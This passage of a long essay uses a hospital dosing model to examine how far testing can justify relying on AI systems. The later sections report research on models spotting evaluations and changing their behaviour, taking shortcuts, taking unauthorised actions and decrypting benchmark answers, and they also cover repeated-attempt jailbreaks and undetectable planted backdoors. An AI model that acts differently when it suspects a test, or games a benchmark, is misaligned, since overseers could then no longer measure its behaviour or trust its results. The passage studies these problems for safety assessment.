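Suppose a dose turns out to be badly wrong. If a broken sensor caused the error, something abnormal happened, and the doctor had normic support for believing that the dose was right. If there is no explanation beyond the fact that such networks get one dose in 10,000 wrong, the doctor's evidence was like the ticket owner's. It is not obvious which description fits a neural network. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, says that when deep learning fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong", but there may be an explanation that nobody has found.

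Even if Smith is right about belief, the hospital does not need normic support to rely on the model. If the lottery prize is \$500,000, a ticket is worth 50 cents on average, and its owner could sensibly sell it for 60 cents without believing that it lost. Normic support would also be a poor guide to choosing equipment. If one insulin pump fails at random once in a million uses, and another fails once in 100 uses but always because of a fault that engineers can identify, only the second gives normic support for believing that it will work. Patients should still prefer the first. Explanations matter to the hospital mainly because it can often prevent failures it can explain.

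### Relying on certifiers

Most users cannot assess the indicators of a system's reliability. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes a police officer using a robot to explore a suspected bomb laboratory. Hundreds of developers may have worked on the robot's software, and the officer knows nothing about how well they did their work.

The officer is also part of the process that produces the belief. When the screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may feel certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. Durán gives the medical example of a network that correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. Doctors assumed that the patients being compared had received the same care, but the prediction reflected differences in care. A doctor who concluded that asthma patients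 needed less treatment could have put them in danger. Reliable outputs therefore don't guarantee that people will form reliable beliefs from them.

Schmidt and Blatt propose that institutions certify AI systems by assessing each system together with its users. Developers would have to give certifiers a "construction model" listing the main design choices and known problems, so some transparency is still necessary. Users would then have to assess the certifier, which is easier than assessing the system because outsiders can count how many certified systems later failed, and people already rely on such institutions for bridges and medicines.

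But a certifier's mistakes limit how much confidence its certificates can justify. Suppose it certifies that a dosing model fails at most once in 10,000 doses, but one certificate in 20 is wrong, and the models with wrong certificates fail once in 100. For a hospital that knows only this, the probability of a bad dose could be as high as

$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0006$$

or about one in 1,700, roughly six times the hospital's limit.

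### From justified belief to justified action

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020), Smart, James and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but deny that it can justify a decision with serious moral consequences. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. A prisoner who stays in jail longer because of a score needs a way to contest it and someone who must answer for the decision, and an accurate score provides neither. They propose a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the model.

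They also object that a prisoner cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances. That is true of a fixed scoring formula but less true of today's language models, which can consider an explanation, although nobody can hold them responsible for what they decide.

Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief is not enough, partly because one prediction can support different treatments. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first.

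Reliabilists can accept all this, because reliabilism is a theory of belief. Even if mathematicians proved that COMPAS computes its formula exactly, a prisoner could still object that the formula is unfair. Human procedures can also reduce reliability. If doctors override the dosing model on 1% of doses and get one in 100 of those badly wrong, they add one bad dose in every 10,000, which is the most the hospital allows.

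### Whether a proof is better than a very high probability

Some claims can have either kind of support. One is the claim that a large odd number $n$ is prime. The Miller–Rabin test starts by writing

$$n - 1 = 2^s d$$

with $d$ odd. The tester picks a random number $a$ between 2 and $n-2$, finds the remainder when $n$ divides $a^d$, and then squares that remainder up to $s-1$ times, taking the remainder again after each squaring. If $n$ is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is $n-1$. If neither happens, $n$ is certainly not prime. Otherwise it passes the round.

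For example, 221 is 13 times 17, and 220 is $2^2 \times 55$. With $a = 174$ the remainders are 47 and 220, so 221 passes although it is composite (not prime). With $a = 137$ they are 188 and 205, which shows that 221 is composite. Michael Rabin proved that a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices of $a$. It therefore passes $k$ independent rounds with probability at most $4^{-k}$, which is less than one in a trillion for 20 rounds.

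That is the probability that a composite number passes, which differs from the probability that a number that has passed is composite. Only about one in 345 odd 300-digit numbers is prime. If someone picks one of these odd numbers at random and it passes 20 rounds, the probability that it is composite is at most about one in 3 billion.

Mathematicians do not accept a probabilistic test such as Miller–Rabin as a proof. In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof*, Don Fallis (1997) looked for an epistemic reason for this, one to do with knowledge rather than taste or custom, and found none. Published proofs sometimes contain mistakes, and some are too long for one person to check. If a small chance of error ruled out the Miller–Rabin test, it would rule out many published proofs too.

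Kenny Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, replies that reading an ordinary proof can be enough to convince an expert. With a probabilistic proof, the reader also has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random. A dishonest author could report that 221 passed for 21, 47, 174 and 200, without mentioning that it fails for every other choice from 2 to 219. Readers can avoid this problem by running the test with their own random numbers. Similarly, a hospital that doubts a vendor's test results can try the model on its own cases, although that takes far longer than testing a number.

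Smith's standard suggests another difference. A composite number can pass 20 rounds through bad luck alone, but a published proof of a false statement must contain a mistake. This difference does not make mistakes in proofs rarer than one in a trillion.

The difference matters in practice when an attacker chooses the number being tested. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, advertised an error rate of $2^{-80}$ for its primality test, but Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, constructed composite numbers that it accepted as prime with probability 1/16. The default settings used very few rounds, which is enough for randomly chosen numbers but not for numbers chosen to pass the test. With enough rounds, the attack would have failed, because the error bound of $4^{-k}$ for $k$ rounds holds for every composite number.

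Fallis therefore seems right that a probability can be as good as a proof, at least when the bound holds for every case and the tester supplies the randomness. In a failure rate measured on a hospital ward, the randomness comes instead from which patients happened to arrive, and next year's patients may not resemble them. A proof about the dosing model would be better evidence than that failure rate if the proof's assumptions were more secure than the assumption that the patients will stay the same.

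### A limit on robustness

A small sticker can make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. It seems reasonable to demand that a trustworthy system behave robustly, meaning that it behaves the same way on all sufficiently similar inputs. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that there is a limit to what anyone can demand. The theorem concerns four attractive principles:

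- Factivity: if a system shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Robustness: whenever a system shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: if a system does not show a trustworthy behaviour on every input, there is some input on which it robustly does not show it.
- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the system's resistance to being tricked into it by a slight change of input. (The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore.)

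No account of robustness and trustworthiness can satisfy all four unless trustworthy behaviour is trivial. Behaviour is trivial if, among the inputs similar to any given one, the system shows it on all or on none, which rules out borderline cases.

Suppose the behaviour is recommending more than 5 units, and two blood-sugar readings are similar if they differ by less than 0.1 millimoles per litre. The model recommends more than 5 units at a reading of 15. If this behaviour is robust at 15, the model also recommends more than 5 units at 14.95. If it is robust at 14.95, the model does the same at 14.9, and so on down to 4, where such a dose could kill. A useful model therefore has to switch to 5 units or fewer at some reading between 15 and 4, and its behaviour cannot be robust just above that reading.

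The general proof uses a reading just below the switch. The model recommends 5 units or fewer there but more at some similar reading, so a slight change can trick it into a high dose, meaning more than 5 units. By Moore-closure, resistance to this trick is itself a trustworthy behaviour. Since the model lacks that resistance just below the switch, Countermodels implies that there is some reading at which it robustly lacks it. A slight change could then trick the model at that reading and at every similar one. But the model can be tricked into a high dose only where it isn't already recommending one, so it doesn't recommend a high dose at that reading or at any similar one. No slight change from that reading can therefore lead to a high dose, which contradicts the claim that the model could be tricked there.

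Hornischer considers two ways to weaken robustness. The first lets each input have its own margin of similarity, however small. The Countermodels principle then fails and nontrivial robust behaviour becomes possible, but typical neural-network classifiers would count as robust whatever their training. The second, more promising option requires the same behaviour on most nearby inputs, giving closer ones more weight. This option can also avoid triviality by giving up Countermodels, but it brings back the lottery paradox, because a system might robustly show each of two behaviours without robustly showing both together.

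The theorem does not rule out safety proofs about behaviour that a system shows on every input. Such behaviour is trivial in Hornischer's sense, but it can still be exactly what the hospital wants. For example, the ceiling program never outputs more than 10 units, so there is no borderline input at which it would start to exceed that limit. The theorem does limit what the hospital can demand of the model's choice between a low dose and a high one.

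### Whether trust also needs good will

Some accounts, such as Annette Baier's in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), tie trust to good will. On these accounts, a machine without good will can't be trustworthy, however strong the evidence that it is reliable. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that "trustworthy AI" is then an incoherent goal. They also consider C. Thi Nguyen's view that trust is an unquestioning attitude, like a climber's towards a rope. People could have that attitude towards a machine, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs think anyone responsible for deploying or regulating AI would be negligent to adopt it.

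None of this prevents justified reliance, but it affects how much the evidence has to cover. A nurse who cares about a patient will usually question an absurd dose even if no rule requires it, but the hospital cannot assume the dosing model will do the same. Engineers could train the model to ask for help when a record looks wrong, but its reliability would then also depend on whether it asks often enough.

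## Measuring reliability by testing

The hospital allows the dosing model to get at most one dose in 10,000 badly wrong (the hospital's numbers are again illustrative). The most direct test is to run the model on patients' records and have specialists check each dose. The number of records the hospital needs depends on how rare the failures have to be.

### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers want $n$ to be large enough that a system with failure rate $p$ would rarely get through, and by convention "rarely" means 5% of the time:

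$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

For a failure rate of one in 10,000, $n$ is about 30,000 doses, which a ward giving 200 doses a day reaches in five months. A rate of one in a million requires 3 million doses, or 41 years on that ward. Testing for the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of operation, or about 340,000 years.

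If the model gets all 30,000 doses right, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would make at least one mistake in at least 95% of such tests. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. Even a model that fails only once in 100,000 doses, a tenth of the rate the hospital allows, would make a mistake in about a quarter of such tests.

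The hospital can allow for one failure if it tests more doses. It then needs the probability of zero or one failure to be 5%:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

This gives an $n$ of about $4.74/p$, or 47,400 doses. Allowing two failures takes 63,000 doses, and allowing three takes 77,500. Before testing starts, the hospital has to choose how many failures to allow. If it planned to test 30,000 doses and extended the test to 47,400 only after seeing a failure, a model that fails once in 10,000 doses would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

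The vendor's test of 100,000 adult doses seemed to meet the hospital's limit if only the six clearly dangerous doses counted as failures. But a model that fails on average once in 10,000 doses would fail six or fewer times in about 13% of such tests. The test would have shown with 95% confidence that the model met the limit only if there had been four or fewer failures.

### The uncertainty in a benchmark score

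Scores for AI systems often come from far fewer trials. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, with ten scored episodes of each. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes. If the episodes are independent, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate is approximately

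$$0.61 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{100}}$$

or 51% to 71%.

But the episodes are not independent, because they are grouped by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, while no model finished with a single item of laundry in the washing machine. All ten episodes of a task also started from the same notes, which the model had written during practice, so one misleading note could spoil all ten. For predicting how the model would do at a new household task, the sample size is therefore ten tasks. The interval calculated from the ten task scores is at least as wide as 39% to 83%.

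### Starting from prior beliefs

Bayesian statisticians treat the failure rate as uncertain. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how probable each failure rate is before the test, and update it with the results. Petrolo and colleagues explain that the dog trainer who rejected the label "wolf" had a different prior from someone who knows nothing about dogs.

The simplest prior is uniform, which makes every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally probable. After $n$ successes and no failures, the expected failure rate is

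$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 30,000 correct doses, the expected error rate is one in 30,002, and the probability that the true rate is below one in 10,000 is 95%, which matches the earlier calculation. The expected rate falls to one in 10,000 after only 9,998 correct doses, which still leaves a 37% probability that the true rate is above the hospital's limit. The hospital therefore has to decide whether it is enough for the expected rate to meet the limit, or whether it needs to be fairly sure that the true rate does.

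A uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the model gets more than half of all doses wrong, which is absurdly pessimistic for a product that a vendor is willing to sell. A better prior would reduce the amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out by how much. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

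$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the prior. When $a$ is 1, $b$ acts like extra hours of failure-free running that the observer credits to the program before the test. An observer with no prior belief sets $b$ to 0. After any period without failure, the chance of another period of the same length is then exactly 50%. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore take a billion hours of testing. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, has to set $b$ to 999,000. Nearly all of the confidence then comes from the prior and almost none from the test.

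A developer's track record cannot easily justify such a prior. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product all $n$ times it was used, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because new products are never quite like the old ones.

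People often know something about a system in advance but cannot honestly specify a whole distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), asks them only for a statement or two and then assumes the least favourable prior that fits. Suppose the hospital is 90% sure, from the vendor's development records, that the model fails at most once in 100,000 doses, and has no other opinion. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly one in 100,000. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where an unacceptable model is hardest to catch. After $n$ correct doses, the odds that the model is acceptable are

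$$\frac{0.9 \times (1-10^{-5})^n}{0.1 \times (1-10^{-4})^n}$$

The odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after about 8,300 doses instead of 30,000. If the hospital were only 50% sure at the start, it would need about 33,000 doses, so a weak prior belief would not reduce the testing needed.

This calculation no longer works after a single failure. The hospital's statement is compatible with a 90% chance that the model is perfect, and one failure reduces that chance to zero. Zhao and colleagues (2019) address this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* by adding a lower bound on the failure rate, set so low that no system of the kind could plausibly beat it.

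### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight control system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. A system at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. One failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

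Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini show why the returns diminish. When one command and control system was tested, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the record of another program, on the generous assumption that the trend would continue. The program would have reached the flight control standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

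Using several programs and comparing their answers doesn't avoid the problem, because programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1% of patients' records are difficult, and each of two dosing models gets 1% of those wrong and none of the others. Each model fails once in 10,000 doses. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same dose once in 100 million. Because both fail only on difficult records, they do so once in a million, a hundred times as often. Experiments with programs written by separate teams also found that using several versions helped, but much less than independence would imply. To measure how often all the versions fail together, testers must still wait for a very rare event.

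These results concern testing by itself, and they do not rule it out for slow systems, which receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could test a system that receives one input a day to the flight control standard in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. The dosing model is also a slow system. At a tenth of a second per dose, testers could run it on 30,000 records in 50 minutes and 3 million in three and a half days.

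The hospital will find it difficult to know the right answers. A specialist who needs five minutes per record would take 2,500 hours to check 30,000 doses. If specialists misjudge one dose in 1,000, they will misjudge about 30 of them, ten times as many mistakes as the model may make. A second specialist would have to review at least the doses on which the first and the model disagree.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest of its four safety integrity levels, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

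### What driverless cars have shown

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the sample-size formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to test them for 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

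Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered almost exactly that distance, mostly carrying passengers. In September, *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles* (Dow, 2026) reported the latest figures, which cover 271.3 million miles with no human driver through the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and differences.

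| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 79 | about 437 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 182 | about 1,023 |

Chance cannot explain the difference in injuries. If Waymo's cars had 3 serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over that distance is 0.6 to 8.8. Even the top of that range is 85% below the figure for human drivers. For crashes with any injury, the same calculation puts the reduction between 79% and 85%.

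At this point, errors in the comparison matter more than chance. About a third of human drivers' injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for all injuries to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, offers a partly independent check. The institute's researchers reviewed crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. However, they relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

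There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries. If none of the three or so serious crashes killed anyone, 271.3 million miles would still fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If one of them did, the company would need 435 million miles. It could reach that by the middle of 2027, because the fleet has added about 50 million miles in the three months since the end of March, when the total was just over 220 million (Waymo 2026). The national death rate is also a rough benchmark for taxis in a few cities, since it includes motorways and country roads.

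A large drop in serious crashes makes it likely that deaths have dropped too. This assumes that about the same share of serious crashes are fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. Driverless cars could avoid nearly all the crashes that tired or drunk people cause and still have a rare fault that kills several people at once. Ruling that out requires more miles of driving or some other kind of evidence.

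A clean record in a single city can be weak evidence of safety. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

### When a clean record misleads

All these calculations hold only if the test inputs resemble the conditions of use. Waymo's record provides little evidence of how its cars would drive in snow, because the cities where it operates get hardly any. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another, because nobody can measure how demanding an environment is.

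The dosing model has the same problem with children. If one dose in 20 goes to a child, a test of 30,000 doses from the mixed ward includes only 1,500 for children. If none of those failed, the hospital could claim only that the failure rate for children is below one in 500, which is much weaker than its limit requires. It would have to test 600,000 doses, or more than eight years of the ward's records, to include 30,000 for children. It would do better to collect children's records from other hospitals.

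Trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 30,000 doses come from 300 patients who received 100 each. If the model misreads a patient's kidney function, it may get every one of that patient's doses wrong. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per patient and $\rho$ measures how similar results are within one patient, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the 30,000 doses are worth about 2,750. With $\rho$ at 1 they are worth only 300, and a perfect score shows only that the model fails fewer than one patient in 100. The hospital can largely avoid this by taking one dose from each of 30,000 patients.

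Driverless cars can also fail together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city at the same time. In a rate per million miles, these stops count as separate events, even though the power cut caused them all.

Strictly, a test result applies only to the version tested. Waymo's 271 million miles span several years of software, so they are better evidence about the company's cars over that period than about the current release. If the dosing vendor updates its model every month, each version handles only about 6,000 doses on the ward, enough to support a failure rate of one in 2,000. The hospital could run its stored records through every new version in under an hour. But if the vendor uses the same records to find and fix faults, a good score on them no longer shows how well the model works for new patients.

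The last assumption is that nobody is looking for failures on purpose. If a language model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a user who asks once will almost certainly not get it, but one who writes a program to ask 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. A user who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts. Test results can also mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

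### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers can sometimes estimate how often a rare failure occurs without waiting for it to happen by chance. In one method, importance sampling, they test the inputs most likely to cause failures and then correct for how rare those inputs are. Suppose clerks misplace the decimal point in a patient's weight once in 100,000 records, and the dosing model gets 20% of those records badly wrong. In random testing, this failure would appear about once in 500,000 doses. If the hospital instead tests the model on 1,000 made-up records with misplaced decimal points, it will see about 200 failures. It can then multiply that 20% failure rate by one in 100,000 to estimate how often the failure occurs in normal use. The estimate covers only this fault, so the model's overall failure rate could be much higher if it has faults the hospital did not think of.

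Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested an automated form of this idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to estimate how often random text from a given source would make a small language model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running about 4 billion samples. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in random sampling.

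Researchers tested two ways to estimate how often a very small language model would output a particular token. Importance sampling searched for inputs that made the token more likely. Activation extrapolation ran the model on ordinary inputs, recorded how far the token's score fell short of the winning score, fitted a probability distribution to the results and calculated how often the token would win. Both were more accurate than random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Extrapolation might still be useful because it does not require finding an input that causes the failure. Outputting a single token is very different from a harmful action by a large model, which may take thousands of tokens and has no exact definition.

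Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic studied larger models and more realistic failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Most questions have almost no chance of producing a harmful answer, but a few have a much higher chance. The team estimated this chance for each question in a modest sample and looked at how the highest value grew with sample size. They found that $-\ln p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest chance among $n$ questions, falls roughly as a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ divides $-\ln p_{\max}$ by about the same number.

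Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces a harmful answer once in 9 million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 3,000. Then $-\ln p_{\max}$ has halved, from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer once in 55 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 7. A developer who had tested only the first 100 questions would probably never have seen a harmful answer.

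Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, and 86% of their forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem will appear after release, but too rough for the hospital, because its limit and the nurses' error rate differ by a factor of ten. The method also assumes that the questions people ask after release come from the same source as the test questions.

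Later work applies a similar idea to people who search for failures by repeating an attack. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng et al., 2026) used 100 attempts per harmful request to predict what share of requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The method covers attackers who keep trying random variations, but not those who invent a new kind of attack.

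The hospital uses importance sampling to look for faults, and an ordinary count of failures to decide whether the model passes. The vendor corrects the faults behind the model's 20 dangerous or borderline doses. The hospital then collects 47,400 adult records from several hospitals, one per patient, and decides in advance to allow one failure. The corrected model gets one dose badly wrong, so it passes. This result applies only to adults and to that version, and only if the model did not treat the test records differently from those of real patients.

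## Testing systems that can tell they are being tested

In the hospital example, the dosing model passed its test, but it may have treated the test records differently from real ones. Suppose every real record names the nurse, but the test records leave that field blank. If the model calculates doses differently when the field is blank, the hospital hasn't measured how it calculates doses for real records. A model's ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness.

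Running more trials reduces sampling error, but not the error that arises when a system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised a laboratory emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A laboratory could have repeated its test a thousand times and got a clean result every time. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

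### Why more tests do not help

Suppose the hospital sees a 1% chance that its model is "test-only", meaning that it gives good doses in tests but gets one in ten badly wrong on the ward. Otherwise the model is ordinary and behaves the same in both places. If an ordinary model passes each test with probability $s$, and a test-only model always passes, the probability that the model is test-only after $n$ passes is

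$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,s^n}$$

If ordinary models never fail, $s$ is 1 and the probability stays at 1% however large $n$ is. If they fail once in 10,000 doses, 30,000 passes raise the probability to 17%, because only 5% of ordinary models would have passed every time.

A single failure would rule out a test-only model that never fails tests. But a test-only model might make mistakes in tests as often as an ordinary model does. In that case, no test result would change the probability from 1%.

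That 1% is too high for the hospital. Even if ordinary models never failed, the expected rate of bad doses on the ward would be 1% of one in ten, or one in 1,000, which is ten times the hospital's limit. To get the probability below 0.1%, as it must, the hospital needs evidence that is less likely to come from a test-only model than from an ordinary one.

### How well models recognise tests

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. They had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random transcript of a test as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for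 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a simple human baseline did better than the best model.

Li and colleagues gave 746 transcripts, many of them newer, to 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. A question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another, so the team chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. The writing style of the model that produced the real-use transcripts also affects the scores, enough to change the ranking.

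Less advanced models are catching up in their ability to detect tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability increases with model size according to a power law. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

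Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell they are being tested when someone asks them. They treat the scores as an upper bound on how well models notice this unprompted. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. The evidence on how often it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

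A model may behave better or worse when it recognises a test, so the test can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes tests for scheming in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, warn that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a similar finding at Google DeepMind, where Gemini took more unethical actions in scenarios that it treated as puzzles.

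Recognising a test can also make a model look more capable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports about 4,100 simulated sessions in which another model probed the model's behaviour, and warns that flaws in the simulated computers can give the test away. Anthropic's researchers also examined the internal activity of an early version, mostly in sessions that monitoring had already flagged. In some, the model treated the situation as a test without saying so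 and behaved well, while in others it took an unauthorised action even though it treated the situation as a test.

Anthropic published figures for the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company says little about what the model would have chosen had it not been aware of a test. Without that information, nobody can tell how far to correct the audit's results, or in which direction.

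*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that gave models a task that tempted them to take a shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A benchmark that opened with that line would have understated Fable 5.2's rate about fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

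### Triggers that no efficient test can find

In theory, a model can carry a trigger that testers have practically no chance of finding. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) using digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Such a model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, so testers without the key would have to forge one. If a random input had a $2^{-128}$ chance of containing a valid signature, someone who had run a billion random tests a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 billion of finding the trigger.

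The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a feasible amount of time, a standard assumption in cryptography, and that a dishonest developer planted the trigger on purpose. If testers can only run the model, the result applies to models of any kind. If they can also inspect its weights and training data, the paper proves the result only for certain learning methods.

The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces such triggers. It gives the hospital little reason to doubt a failure rate measured on ordinary patients, because their records would almost never contain a valid signature by accident. The danger comes from whoever holds the key, and testing cannot remove it, so the hospital has to consider who trained the model and limit what a bad recommendation can do. The ceiling program, for instance, stops any dose above 10 units, whatever triggered it.

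The theorem is about detecting triggers and leaves open whether someone could remove one without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues studied that question in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025).

### Making tests more like real use

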